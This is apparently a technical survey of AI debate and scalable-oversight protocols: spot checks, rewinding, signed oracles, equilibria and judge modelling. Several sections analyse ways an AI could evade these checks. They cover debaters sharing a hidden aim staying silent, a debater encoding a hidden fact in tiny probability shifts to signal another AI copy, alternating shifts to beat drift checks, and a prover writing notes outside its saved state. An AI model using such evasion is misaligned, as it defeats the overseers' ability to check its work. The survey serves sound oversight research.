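Shamir's method turns logic into arithmetic. Suppose Alice claims that three of the four ways to set the variables in the formula "x or y" make it true. The polynomial f(x, y) = x + y − xy equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so Alice is claiming that the four values of f add up to 3.

1. Alice sends g(x) = x + 1, which she says is f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The judge checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3.
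2. The judge picks a random number for x, say 5. Alice now has to defend the claim that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) equals g(5), which is 6.
3. Alice sends h(y) = 5 − 4y, which she says is f(5, y). The judge checks that h(0) + h(1) = 6.
4. The judge picks 7 for y and works out f(5, 7) directly. The result is −23, the same as h(7).

If Alice claimed that all four settings worked, she would need a false polynomial in step 1, such as 2x + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random x almost always leaves her defending another false claim, in this case that the next sum is 11. With a thousand variables the sum has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ terms, but the judge needs only a thousand rounds. (The real protocol uses remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers manageable.)

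In step 4 the judge evaluates f at numbers other than 0 and 1. Suppose the formula depends on whether people consider a contract clause fair, and x and y are the two binary digits of the clause's number. The judge would have to ask someone about the clause whose first digit is 5 and whose second digit is 7, which doesn't exist. If a program decided which clauses were fair, the judge could translate the program's code into a polynomial and evaluate that, but nobody has code for human judgment.

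Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that IP = PSPACE is false once computations can consult a black box, or oracle, so a cleverer proof couldn't extend it to that setting. Richard Chang and colleagues proved in 1994 that if an oracle's answers are random, the two classes differ with probability 1. The PCP theorem, which lets a judge check a specially encoded proof by reading three random bits of it, also fails for some oracles. The PSPACE theorem for debate still holds because every variable is 0 or 1 by the end of the game, so the judge only has to ask about clauses that exist.

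### Does a useful theorem have to relativize?

Chen and colleagues quote UK AISI's alignment team as holding that a result about interactive proofs "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. The main reason is that we can question people but can't inspect how they reach their answers. Guan and colleagues add that nobody knows what abilities future AI systems will have, so it is safer to rely on theorems that hold whatever the oracle can do.

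Taken literally, the rule is too strict. Whether a function returns the right value on a given input is a question about code, and classical proofs work well for it. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum have designed "self-proving" models, which learn to give an answer together with an interactive proof that it is correct. UK AISI's team, however, presents the rule as a heuristic for messier settings, where the judge is something like a person.

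Even in those settings, the rule is stricter than necessary. A relativizing theorem has to hold even for oracles whose answer to one question gives no information about any other, and people are more consistent than that. A theorem that relied on this consistency would not relativize, but it could still be useful. Conversely, the PSPACE theorem for debate relativizes but needs debaters with unlimited computing power. The heuristic is good at ruling out proofs that implicitly require a person's source code, but it doesn't test whether the remaining theorems matter in practice.

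### The limit for a single prover

Doubly-efficient debate lets a judge check a long computation with a single human answer. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved that no protocol with one prover can come close to this for every computation that consults an oracle. "ROM" stands for the random oracle model, in which each answer is chosen independently at random and then stays fixed. For every time limit *t*, they describe a computation of about *t* steps that a judge can't check with substantially fewer than *t* questions to the oracle. This is true even if the prover and the judge exchange many messages, the judge may compute for much longer than *t* steps, and the protocol only has to resist lying provers that run in polynomial time.

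The contract with 50 million questions shows why. Suppose that every answer is favourable and that an honest Alice convinces the judge, who asks *m* of the questions. If one answer, chosen at random, is instead unfavourable, the contract is bad, but a dishonest Alice can send exactly the messages that an honest Alice would send about a good contract. The judge can then notice the difference only by asking that one question, and the chance of this is at most *m* in 50 million. A judge who accepts good contracts at least two-thirds of the time and bad ones at most one-third of the time must therefore ask about 17 million questions.

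Cryptography usually stops liars by making a successful lie require too much computation. It can't help here, because the dishonest Alice does the same work as the honest one and changes a single answer along the way.

Barbara and colleagues also prove that when Alice supplies a solution that people have to approve, her messages can't be much shorter than the solution, even if the judge may ask a polynomial number of questions. Suppose a solution has 1,000 bits and Alice sends only 100. She could send 2¹⁰⁰ different messages, and if the judge asks a million questions after each, that makes about 2¹²⁰ questions in all. These can cover only a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate solutions.

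Debate avoids the limit on questions because Bob uses his own predictions to go through the 50 million answers and tells the judge which one to check. Without Bob, the computation, the oracle or Alice must have some special property.

### Spot checks

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues showed that a judge doesn't need Bob if the verdict doesn't depend on a few answers. They call a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when anyone changes up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. The definition also covers cases where a changed answer changes the program's later queries.

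Suppose the review of research on caffeine needs 10,000 human judgments, and its conclusion would stay the same if any 1,000 of them were wrong, so ε is 0.1. If Alice reports the wrong conclusion, more than 1,000 of her answers must be false. A judge who checks 20 answers at random has less than a 13% chance of missing every false one, and checking 44 lowers that chance to below 1%.

This works only if Alice can't change her answers after learning which ones the judge will check. The judge also has to know that the conclusion really follows from her answers, without redoing the whole review. The most economical protocol in the paper uses cryptography for both:

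1. Alice runs the program and lists every question with its answer. She sends the judge a short fingerprint of the list, computed in such a way that nobody can feasibly find a second list with the same fingerprint.
2. She proves that she knows a list with this fingerprint on which the program reaches her conclusion. Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol does this with short messages. The list already contains the human answers, so this step concerns only ordinary code.
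3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random. Alice reveals them and proves that they belong to the list.
4. A person answers the chosen questions, and the judge accepts if every answer matches.

The number of human answers depends only on ε, and the judge's own running time is proportional to the input length plus 1/ε, apart from a security factor. The guarantee covers only dishonest provers that run in polynomial time, because one with unlimited computation could find two lists with the same fingerprint.

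Chen and colleagues also give a version that resists a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power, but the judge has to do more work. If the program asks ℓ questions in *d* stages, each depending on earlier answers, the judge needs about *d*/ε human answers. The judge's own computation includes a term of about *d*εℓ*D*, where *D* is the depth of the program's circuit. With ε, *d* and *D* fixed, asking ten times as many questions makes this term about ten times as large but requires no more human answers.

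The paper oddly introduces the problem with a legal contract in which every passage must be correct, which is about as far from robust as a task can be. Chen and colleagues suggest majority votes as a remedy. These help against accidental errors, but robustness has to hold for the worst choice of errors. If 101 people answer each of the 50 million questions, changing 51 answers to one question can still spoil the verdict. That is about one answer in 100 million, so the protocol would need around 200 million spot checks, four times as many as it would take to ask every question once. The paper lists as an open problem how to formalize the idea that redundancy makes natural tasks robust.

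Uniform spot checks also do badly when one answer matters much more than the rest. Suppose a drug needs a clean factory and success in a majority of 9,999 trials. If only the factory answer is false, a uniform check finds it one time in 10,000. Li and colleagues' protocol weights its choice of which answer to check, and would pick the factory about a third of the time if Alice claims that every trial succeeded.

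### Oracles that are polynomials

Chen and colleagues have another protocol for fragile computations. It needs only one query, but it requires the oracle itself to be a low-degree polynomial.

Alice commits to two polynomials, *G* and *F*. The values *G*(1), *G*(2) and so on are the program's questions to the oracle, and *F*(1), *F*(2) and so on are the oracle's answers. If Alice is honest, *F* equals the oracle applied to *G* at every point, not just at the points that encode questions. The judge picks a random number *u*, and Alice reveals *G*(*u*) and *F*(*u*). The judge asks the oracle about *G*(*u*) and compares the answer with *F*(*u*). If even one of Alice's answers is false, *F* and the oracle applied to *G* are different polynomials, and two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and 2¹²⁸ possible values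 of *u*, a false answer passes the check with probability below 10⁻³⁰.

The protocol has the same weakness as Shamir's method. *G*(*u*) is almost never one of the program's real questions, so the oracle has to answer at points like clause (5, 7). People can't do this, though a database can in principle, because there is a standard way to extend a table of zeros and ones to a polynomial. But the value at a new point generally depends on every entry in the table, so the judge does little work while someone trustworthy has to process the whole database to answer its single query. Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, which would be a more plausible assumption about people.

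### Rewinding Alice

Alice is a program, so whoever runs her can save her state and restore it later. In October 2026, Guan and colleagues used this ability to replace the cryptography in the spot checks. Barnes and colleagues had used copies of a debater in a similar way for cross-examination, but Guan and colleagues' protocol has no Bob.

Alice runs the computation and prepares an encoded record of every step, which she doesn't send. The judge saves Alice's state, asks her for one symbol of the record, then restores the saved state before asking for another, so she has no memory of the earlier question. Her reply to each question therefore can't depend on the others, which is equivalent to her having fixed the record in advance. The judge uses these symbols to check that the record is consistent and reaches Alice's conclusion, then selects some oracle questions at random and compares her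 answers with the oracle's.

For an ε-robust computation, the judge asks the oracle on the order of 1/ε questions. Even with unlimited computing power, Alice can get a false answer accepted with probability at most 1/3, and repeating the protocol makes this probability arbitrarily small. After reading the program once, the judge needs time roughly proportional to 1/ε plus the lengths of the input and output. If ε isn't too small, an honest Alice needs only a constant factor more time than the computation itself.

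Guan and colleagues are unsure whether it is wise to base oversight on unproven cryptographic assumptions, which AI is putting under growing scrutiny. They cite AI-discovered results, still under review when they wrote, that are claimed to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They also cite an algorithm that would use those results to solve, in less than exponential time, the elliptic-curve problem behind much of today's encryption. Neither is an attack on the kind of fingerprints that Chen and colleagues use, but a protocol without cryptography avoids the risk of relying on such assumptions.

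A test of the protocol used the image classifier from the 2018 debate experiment as its oracle. The classifier guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. For each of 50 images, a program ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views, checked each time whether it guessed a particular digit, and took the majority answer. The number of views ranged from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million). The judge typically needed about 76 oracle queries regardless of the number of views, with less than one chance in 2⁴⁰ of accepting a false result. The number of queries did not grow because ε was always about 0.31. If at least 31% of Alice's answers are false, the chance of missing them all in 77 random checks is at most about 2⁻⁴¹.

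At the largest size, the judge took about an eighth as long as running the program directly, and Alice took about 60 times as long. The direct run only looked up stored answers, so the judge's advantage would be larger if each query took longer to answer. In a separate test on a computation without an oracle, rewinding made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than Flock, a current cryptographic proof system.

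The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but not that this task requires it. Guan and colleagues point out that a judge could estimate a majority by sampling about the same number of views without any prover. The protocol is useful for programs that process the answers further or choose later questions based on earlier ones, and the test programs did neither. The researchers also picked images for which the program was fairly robust, and they did not count the work of saving and restoring Alice, although each restoration of a large model requires copying its state.

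Human answers would raise another difficulty, because Alice would have to predict them. If she predicted about 99% of them correctly and the judge checked 76, at least one prediction would be wrong in more than half of honest runs. A judge could allow a few mismatches, since error rates of 1% and 31% are easy to tell apart, but the theorem assumes that Alice's oracle always agrees with the judge's.

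The guarantee fails if Alice can store anything outside the saved state. For example, if she can write to a file, she can note that she answered a question about entry 5,301 and read the note after the judge has restored her. She can then adjust her next answer to fit the last one. A database, a message to another program or even a clock could help her in the same way. Ruling out such channels is realistic for a model on an isolated machine that the judge controls. It is much harder for an agent that searches the web and sends emails while it works, because the judge can't restore the recipients to an earlier state.

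### Checking confidential work

All these protocols let the judge see some of the questions and answers, which is a problem if the data is confidential. A company might want to prove that it has designed a safe and effective drug molecule without revealing the structure. Cryptographers call a proof *zero-knowledge* if the judge learns nothing from it except that the claim is true.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* proves that some computations with an oracle have no such proof, even if the judge may work much longer than the computation takes. For example, a table might have a row for every possible molecule and a column for every laboratory test, with random results throughout. The company claims that some molecule passes every test. If none does, a dishonest Alice can choose a molecule at random, pretend that it passed, and otherwise behave honestly. The judge can expose her only by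 asking for one of that molecule's results, which requires naming the molecule. A judge who can catch this lie must therefore also learn which molecule passes when the claim is true.

Adding Bob doesn't help. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only Alice knows it, Bob and the judge together are in the same position as a judge alone.

The paper addresses this with a *signed* oracle, which attaches a digital signature to each question and answer. Alice runs the whole computation, collects the signatures, and gives a zero-knowledge proof that she holds a complete record in which every signature is valid. The judge never consults the oracle. This works for every oracle, and for fragile computations too, as long as the underlying hash functions are secure. The signer sees all the questions, and everyone must trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and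 keep the key safe.

The paper also proposes signed oracles as a new, general approach to scalable oversight. The approach is convincing for databases and automated laboratory tests, but for human judgment it loses the main advantage of debate. Although Alice can predict what a person would say, she can't forge the person's signature, so someone must answer every question. For the contract, answering them takes 400 years of work before the proof can begin.

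### Does debate assume a truthful debater?

The papers on single provers all criticize debate for relying on one debater to be truthful. The theorems don't assume this. Soundness means that Bob's honest strategy would win against a false claim, but it guarantees nothing if Bob plays a different strategy. Anyone who relies on a debate's verdict therefore has to trust a debater, as these papers argue.

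The protocol requires less trust than the word "truthful" suggests. If Alice's claim is true and she argues for it honestly, she wins whatever Bob does. The judge needs Bob only when Alice is lying, and even then Bob doesn't have to care about the truth, as long as he wants Alice to lose and can find the winning reply.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates this with Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who gained enormous power because legislators passed laws without noticing a few key phrases he had placed in them. The post suggests involving an equally competent anti-Moses in the drafting. The anti-Moses can be just as devious, as long as he profits from exposing Moses. But if both want the same phrase in the law, the legislators hear no objection and conclude that the text is fine.

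This could happen with AI debaters after training, when users rely on Bob to object. If both debaters are copies of a model with a hidden aim, Bob can advance that aim by keeping quiet, and users can't tell from his silence whether the answer is good or bad. The same post expresses the hope that debate will play a role in AI training similar to that of cryptographic protocols in secure computer systems. The comparison is generous to debate, because a good cryptographic protocol protects its user even when everyone else is cheating. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this gap by requiring developers to provide separate evidence of honest behaviour.

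The criticism applies to some debate protocols more than others. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob follows a fixed random procedure, and if its linear program is small enough, the judge can run the procedure in Bob's place.

The table compares what each approach requires, for human answers that don't vary.

| Approach | Answers needed from people | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | 1 | When Alice lies, Bob can find the false step and chooses to report it |
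| Spot checks with cryptography | About 2/ε | The verdict survives any fraction ε of wrong answers, and liars can't break the cryptography |
| Polynomial oracle | 1 | The oracle is a low-degree polynomial and answers artificial questions, and liars can't break the cryptography |
| Rewinding | On the order of 1/ε | The verdict survives any fraction ε of wrong answers, and Alice keeps no memory outside the saved state |
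| Signed oracle | All of them | The signer is honest and keeps the key secret, and liars can't break the cryptography |

For the caffeine review, spot checks or rewinding would be the better choice, since collecting 44 human answers is feasible and neither method requires trusting Bob. For the contract, debate is the only approach in the table that saves any human work. By the theorem of Barbara and colleagues, a better single-prover protocol won't change this unless it uses some special property of human judgment or of Alice.

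Every approach in the table also requires someone to write a program that leads to the answer, or at least one that checks Alice's solution. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem how to verify tasks when the judge has no description of the computation. A person is in this position when they train an AI system for a job they don't know how to do.

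## Winning strategies, equilibria and trained behaviour

Suppose a developer trains Alice and Bob by debate and then relies on Alice's answers. A completeness or soundness theorem supports this decision only as part of a longer inference with four premises:

1. An honest winning strategy exists.
2. The debaters can carry it out with the computing power they have.
3. Training finds that strategy, or another that is just as honest.
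4. The trained system keeps behaving that way in use.

The theorems establish that honest winning strategies exist. Doubly-efficient debate also shows that the debaters can carry them out on tasks where Alice can write out the whole argument. Prover-estimator debate and the sensitivity-based protocol show this only partly, because they assume that an honest Alice has a stable argument and can answer her own subclaims. There is no proof for any of these protocols that training will find the honest strategy or that a deployed system will keep following it. An equilibrium theorem describes how the debaters answer at an equilibrium, but whether training ends at one depends on the learning method.

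Lechner and colleagues argue that learning should be central to the subject. They doubt that any AI system will solve worst-case instances of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. If a system seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein structures, they think it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

### Three kinds of equilibrium

Suppose Alice's answer has two parts and Bob has time to check only one. The table gives Alice's payoffs, and Bob's are the negatives.

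| | Bob checks part 1 | Bob checks part 2 | Bob tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice tells the truth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice lies in part 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Alice lies in part 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Honesty isn't *dominant* here (best, or tied for best, whatever Bob does), because if Bob always checks part 1, Alice gets 2 by lying in part 2 and only 1 by telling the truth. It would be dominant if an undetected lie also got her only 1.

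In a *Nash* equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It is a Nash equilibrium for Alice to tell the truth and Bob to toss a coin, because Alice's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 if she lied, and if Alice tells the truth, Bob gets −1 whatever he does.

In a *Stackelberg* equilibrium, Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob replies to it. Telling the truth then earns her 1, while either lie earns her −2. Bob needs a different reply to each lie, but he doesn't have to randomise.

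| Protocol | Honesty is... | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with unlimited computing power | dominant for the side that is right | Find perfect play, which may take exponential time |
| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed human answers | dominant for the side that is right | Teach each debater one polynomial-time strategy |
| Prover-estimator debate | a Stackelberg equilibrium | Keep Bob close to his best reply as Alice changes |
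| Sensitivity-based debate | dominant | Teach Alice to find stable arguments (a programmer can write Bob's procedure) |

Li and colleagues write that training for dominant strategies is much more stable and tractable in practice than training for Stackelberg equilibria. They report no experiment, but the payoff table suggests a reason. Against a truthful Alice, Bob gets −1 whatever he does, so his reward doesn't encourage him to keep tossing the coin. He may drift into always checking part 1. Alice then learns to lie in part 2, Bob switches to checking that part, and the cycle can repeat. If undetected lies earned Alice no more reward than the truth, she would gain nothing from Bob's drift.

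A dominant strategy may have only a tiny advantage. In the sensitivity-based protocol, the chance of catching a lie in a single debate may be so low that the reward provides only a weak training signal.

For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria. Their theorem assumes the players have already reached equilibrium, so it doesn't show that such methods converge when the players are large neural networks. For experiments, they suggest taking Bob's estimates from a language model's token probabilities, or asking the model the same question several times and counting its answers.

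### Games with too many moves

When each move is a piece of text, the payoff table is too large to write out. If a message has 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, the table has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) study games of this size in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*.

One approach to finding an equilibrium is to keep each player's *regret* low. A player's regret after repeated plays of a game is how much more they would have earned by using the best single message every time. If both players' average regret per play in a zero-sum game is close to zero, their average play is close to a Nash equilibrium.

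Suppose each player has an optimization oracle, unrelated to human judgment, that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. In general, best replies alone don't give an efficient method, but adding a random bonus to each message's score before the oracle picks the highest does, because it makes the player harder to predict. Regret then grows in proportion to √(*T* ln *N*), where *T* is the number of plays and *N* is the number of messages. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ messages, ln *N* is about 693, so the average regret falls to 0.01 after roughly seven million plays, ignoring constant factors. The paper's new algorithm also controls a second kind of regret, which matters in games that aren't zero-sum, but the older method with random bonuses is enough for debate.

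The theorem assumes an oracle that can find the best of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ replies. That search is what makes debate hard, and an ordinary training step only moves a model towards somewhat better replies. The theorem also concerns a single table that the players use repeatedly. To cover a stream of new questions, each row would have to be a complete strategy instead of a message, which would make the table far larger. Finally, the equilibrium is an average over the whole history of play, whereas developers normally deploy the last version of a model.

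Chen, Chen and colleagues also tested the value of noise, using GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge on 100 reading-comprehension questions, with the passage hidden from the judge. Adding noise to the judge's feedback and sampling the debaters' replies at random led the judge to correct verdicts more often than in the noiseless control (*p* = 0.045 on a one-sided test). The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't test whether debaters reach an equilibrium.

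### Learning from verdicts

In the model of Lechner and colleagues, the debaters start without knowing what convinces the judge. Each round has four steps:

1. A question arrives, and Alice answers yes or no.
2. Alice and Bob exchange a fixed number of arguments.
3. The judge announces which answer the exchange supports.
4. If Alice's answer was wrong, the round counts as a mistake, but nobody tells the debaters.

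The judge follows a rule from a known class. Under each rule, the right answer to any question is the one that Alice can defend against all replies.

The paper first lets Alice and Bob cooperate to make as few mistakes as possible. It uses trees to define the *debate learning dimension* of a class of rules. Each node of a tree contains a question and has a branch for every answer and exchange of arguments the debaters could choose. Each branch leads to a verdict and the next question. The verdicts on every path must fit at least one rule in the class. A path's score is the largest number of Alice's answers that any such rule makes wrong. The tree's depth is the lowest score of any path, and the dimension is the greatest depth of any tree. The main theorem is that this dimension equals the smallest limit on mistakes that deterministic, cooperating debaters can guarantee. If the dimension is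 infinite, they can't guarantee any finite limit.

When the debaters compete, the paper counts Bob's regret as the number of debates he lost but could have won, and Alice's regret is the number she lost. The number of mistakes is at most the sum of the two regrets, because if Alice gives a wrong answer, she either loses the debate or wins with an argument that Bob could have refuted.

Counting Bob's losses instead can fail badly. Suppose there is one question and Alice has two possible arguments. One forces the right verdict, and the other makes the judge believe whatever Bob says. Alice starts with a random answer and a random argument and changes them only when she loses. She has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the argument that leaves the verdict to Bob. If Bob always agrees with her, she then wins every round and stays wrong forever. If Bob always contradicts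 her, her expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5.

The lazy Bob is as good as any other when judged by worst-case losses, because every Bob always loses to an Alice who knows the forcing argument. If training instead rewarded Bob for each debate he actually won, he would soon learn to contradict Alice.

Another example compares competing with cooperating debaters. The judge always announces the right answer to one special question, whatever the debaters say. The answer to every other question is no, but to be safe from refutation Alice needs an argument that varies unpredictably from question to question. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they learn the special question's answer from a single verdict. A competing Alice can't avoid losing about half her debates in the worst case. So guessing at random on the special question forever doesn't raise her worst-case regret,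 even though she may be wrong half the time.

Lechner and colleagues conclude that learning can be impossible for competing debaters where cooperating ones succeed. But a competing Alice who remembers the verdict on the special question has the same worst-case regret and makes at most one mistake. The example shows that low worst-case regret doesn't guarantee learning, but not that competition prevents it. Cooperation also assumes that both debaters want to find the right answer, and debate is meant for cases where the developer can't count on that.

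A judge's random errors can cause more mistakes than there are errors. Suppose the right answer is the same for every question, but on each question one of the four possible pairs of arguments misleads the judge. If all verdicts follow this rule, a randomized strategy makes fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the process continues. If the judge instead supports the wrong answer in a random third of the rounds, regardless of the arguments, the chance of a wrong verdict is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2, so the verdicts carry no information. Over 3,000 rounds with about 1,000 such errors, Alice makes about 1,500 mistakes.

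If the class has dimension *d* and the judge errs in *k* rounds, some classes force cooperating debaters to make a number of mistakes proportional to *kd*, and a randomized strategy makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average for any class. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, the number of mistakes is *k* plus terms that grow more slowly. These results give developers a reason to worry about careless judging, but nobody has measured the dimension of any realistic class of human judges.

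### Two debaters or three

Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, leaves out training and asks what perfectly rational debaters with their own preferences would do. The debaters know which of two answers is true. They announce their answers in turn, each hearing the earlier ones. If they all agree, the person judging the debate must accept their answer. Otherwise, each debater presents evidence for many rounds and the person chooses an answer.

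Each debater mainly wants the person to pick them, and the person picks at random among the debaters who gave the winning answer. In the main case, each debater also very slightly prefers that the person be wrong, and the truth is slightly easier to support. The larger group of debaters giving the same answer therefore wins, and the true answer wins if there is a tie. The solution is a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, in which every choice is the best one available, even at points that perfect play never reaches.

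Two debaters both tell the truth, since a lone liar would lose the tie. Three debaters all lie:

1. If the first two disagree, the third decides which side wins and has a one-half chance of being picked either way. The slight wish for the person to be wrong tips the choice towards lying.
2. The second debater foresees this. If the first told the truth, the second can lie, have the third join in, and get a half chance instead of a third. If the first lied, a truthful second debater would be outnumbered. The second debater lies in both cases.
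3. The first debater would therefore be outnumbered by telling the truth, so the first one lies too.

The same even-odd pattern holds for any number of debaters, provided the two effects are small enough and the evidence phase is long enough. If the truth is slightly *harder* to support and the debaters slightly want the person to be right, the pattern reverses, so debaters lie when there are two of them and tell the truth when there are three.

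With two debaters, the result depends only on whether the truth is easier to support, which is close to the central claim of the 2018 paper. The three-debater result wouldn't carry over directly to the protocols in the table. Those protocols reward Bob for attacking Alice's answer, whereas in Sornwanee's game nobody has to disagree, and at equilibrium the person never hears a debate.

### Winning with another aim in mind

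Even if training succeeds and Alice wins honestly, she may have many ways to win. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* examines how she could use that freedom. In one example, Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe. She does so with accurate evidence, but selects evidence that also suggests the owner neglected maintenance, which nobody asked her to assess.

The paper gives Alice a task objective, such as winning, and a latent objective, which is anything else she wants from the debate. In *task-admissible latent optimisation*, she pursues both but considers only strategies whose expected task performance stays above a set threshold. The paper analyses one latent objective, which is to convey a hidden fact *Q* that is either +1 or −1. It measures success by the mutual information between *Q* and what the judge sees, which is how much the debate reduces uncertainty about *Q*, in bits.

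In doubly-efficient debate with random human answers, Alice states a probability for each bit of the transcript, and Bob can challenge it. An honest Alice estimates each probability by sampling. A leaking Alice makes the same estimate and then adds Δ if *Q* is +1 or subtracts Δ if *Q* is −1.

Bob makes his own estimate and challenges if it differs from Alice's by at least 1/(2*d*), where *d* is again about 150 times the program's Lipschitz constant *K*. The paper proves that if Δ is below 1/(16*d*) and both debaters take enough samples, Alice's probability of winning is within about 1.3 percentage points of the program's probability of accepting. The information about *Q* grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T* over *T* steps, until it reaches a fixed share of the initial uncertainty.

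Similarly, detecting a coin's bias of Δ takes about 1/Δ² tosses. If *K* = 1, Alice can shift each probability by almost 1/2,400, and the leak becomes substantial after about six million steps. The theorem assumes that every step is uncertain, with a probability between 1% and 99%, and that *Q* is hard to guess beforehand.

A challenge from Bob can make the leak worse because the judge then sees Alice's exact figure. If Alice takes 1,000 samples, her honest estimates are multiples of 0.001. With Δ = 0.0003, she might report 0.5003 for one value of *Q* and 0.4997 for the other, and the judge could infer *Q* from the last digit.

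Without a challenge, a human judge would be unlikely to learn anything. Decoding the transcript requires knowing roughly what the honest probabilities were and how Alice shifts them. Another copy of Alice would know both, so the greater danger is that a transcript the judge considers harmless carries a message to a different AI system.

### Checking for drift

To fix this, the paper lets Bob challenge a series of probabilities as well as a single one. In a drift challenge, he claims that Alice's last *W* probabilities are off in the same direction. The judge re-estimates all *W* and rules against Alice if the errors add up to at least √*W*/(4*d*). When Bob makes these checks, an unbiased Alice with a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5. If she shifts every probability by 1/(*d*√*W*) or more, she wins with probability at most 1/150.

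The sampling burden is severe. The limit 1/(*d*√*W*) is lower than the 1/(16*d*) that Alice could already get away with only if *W* is more than 256. With *K* = 1 and *W* = 10,000, the limit falls to 1/15,000, and a leak at that level needs about 39 times as many steps as before. But the judge has to take about 60 million samples for each of the 10,000 steps. If the steps are human judgments, a single challenge requires around 600 billion answers.

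The check also catches only a steady shift. If Alice adds Δ*Q* on odd-numbered steps and subtracts it on even-numbered ones, her errors cancel over any long window, but a reader who knows the pattern learns as much about *Q* as before. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* acknowledges that its guarantee limits the strategy it studied but doesn't make transcripts confidential. It also suggests shorter debates, less precise figures and restricted access to transcripts, each of which would need its own analysis.

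### Random choice among good answers

Drift checks need a correct probability to compare with Alice's figure, and most open-ended work has no such standard. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) describes an AI system that gives sound advice on which experiments to run but systematically avoids mentioning things the researchers have overlooked. Each piece of advice may earn a high reward, but the pattern across many of them causes harm.

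Their proposal is to make Alice choose unpredictably among good solutions, using a game:

1. Bob privately picks a test that labels some solutions "evil".
2. Alice submits a solution without seeing the test.
3. If the test doesn't flag her solution, she wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce a solution that scores about as well and passes the test.

Suppose a task has eight acceptable solutions and the players have unlimited computing power. At equilibrium, Alice submits one of the eight at random and Bob flags one at random, so Bob wins one game in eight. If Alice submitted a favourite solution half the time, Bob could always flag it and win half the games. Because her equilibrium choice is random, Alice can't use it to send a message or serve a hidden aim.

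This doesn't make every solution safe. Pfau and Irving assume that near every bad solution there is a good one with a similar score, such as the same code without the security hole. Under that assumption, at least half of Alice's solutions are good. One commenter objected that the game could make a well-behaved Alice worse, because Bob would flag harmless solutions and push her towards harmful ones. Pfau and Irving's side replied that the aim is to stop Alice from serving the same hidden purpose across many tasks, but conceded that the game would probably not keep the total number of backdoors in code low.

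Existing training methods with an entropy bonus would also produce random choice among all good solutions if they worked perfectly, but reaching that point is usually intractable. Pfau and Irving hope to make it easier by restricting Bob to tests that a short prompt can describe. Alice then wouldn't have to vary irrelevant details such as variable names. They don't know whether the game still works when the players have limited computing power. Also, if Alice and Bob share a hidden aim, Bob may avoid the tests that would expose it.

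The commenter preferred to penalize Alice for departing from what a person would have written next. The reply was that this penalty needs a constant supply of human work and may limit the system once it is more capable than people. The discussion also produced a test of the game, in which a model is trained to imitate code with security holes and then trained on the game to see whether the rate of security holes returns to normal.

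## Modelling the human judge as an oracle

A debate theorem compares two ways of reaching a verdict. In one, people answer every question that a long program needs answered. In the other, Alice and Bob debate, and people answer far fewer questions. The theorem guarantees that both ways lead to the same verdict if the right debater plays well, so if people would have misjudged the questions in the long program, a perfect debate reproduces their mistake.

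In an online comment, Irving describes debate as a faster way to evaluate a large computation that could in principle be evaluated in full by following every branch. Safety then requires that the full computation stay safe under small disturbances, and that debate training produce one of these safe versions. If people are systematically biased, the first condition can fail, and better training won't fix it.

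The review of the 10,000-clause contract could fail if, for example, one clause charges late payers 2% a month, compounded, when the client wanted less than 25% a year. Most readers multiply by twelve, get 24%, and approve the clause, but the true figure is about 27%. People would still approve it even if they answered all 50 million questions. In the debate, Bob can name exactly the right entry and still lose, because the person who reads it agrees with Alice.

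The oracle in the theorems combines several premises about people, and these can fail separately.

### A fixed answer to every question

A protocol that ends with one human answer works best if the answer doesn't depend on who gives it or when. The transcript check requires this consistency, as does the protocol of Li and colleagues, which rejects Alice's answer after a single loss. Doubly-efficient debate has a version that allows random human answers, but it requires many more of them.

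Prover-estimator debate may also work when the person's answers are somewhat random. Alice's last reward is proportional to the gap between the person's answer and Bob's estimate. If 70% of people would say yes and Bob's estimate is 0.7, she gains nothing on average by disputing it. However, the theorem is about claims that have a correct answer, and a claim that divides people 70 to 30 may not have one.

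Disagreement alone doesn't show that a question has no right answer. People disagree about who committed the crime in a detective story even though the author has already decided. But nobody has already decided whether a contract clause is fair. A developer can define the answer as what most people would say, or most lawyers, or most lawyers after an hour's thought. These definitions can give different answers, and no theorem determines which one the developer should use.

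### Independent errors and shared errors

The theorem for random answers assumes that each answer is an independent draw from a large pool of people. The developer can arrange this just by picking people at random and not letting them confer. Their answers then vary independently around the pool's average, though that average can still be wrong.

The table shows how often a panel gets a yes-or-no question wrong when it takes a majority vote.

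| How people go wrong | One person | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person errs independently 30% of the time | 30% | 8% | About 1 in 77,000 |
| Everyone misjudges the same 30% of questions | 30% | 30% | 30% |
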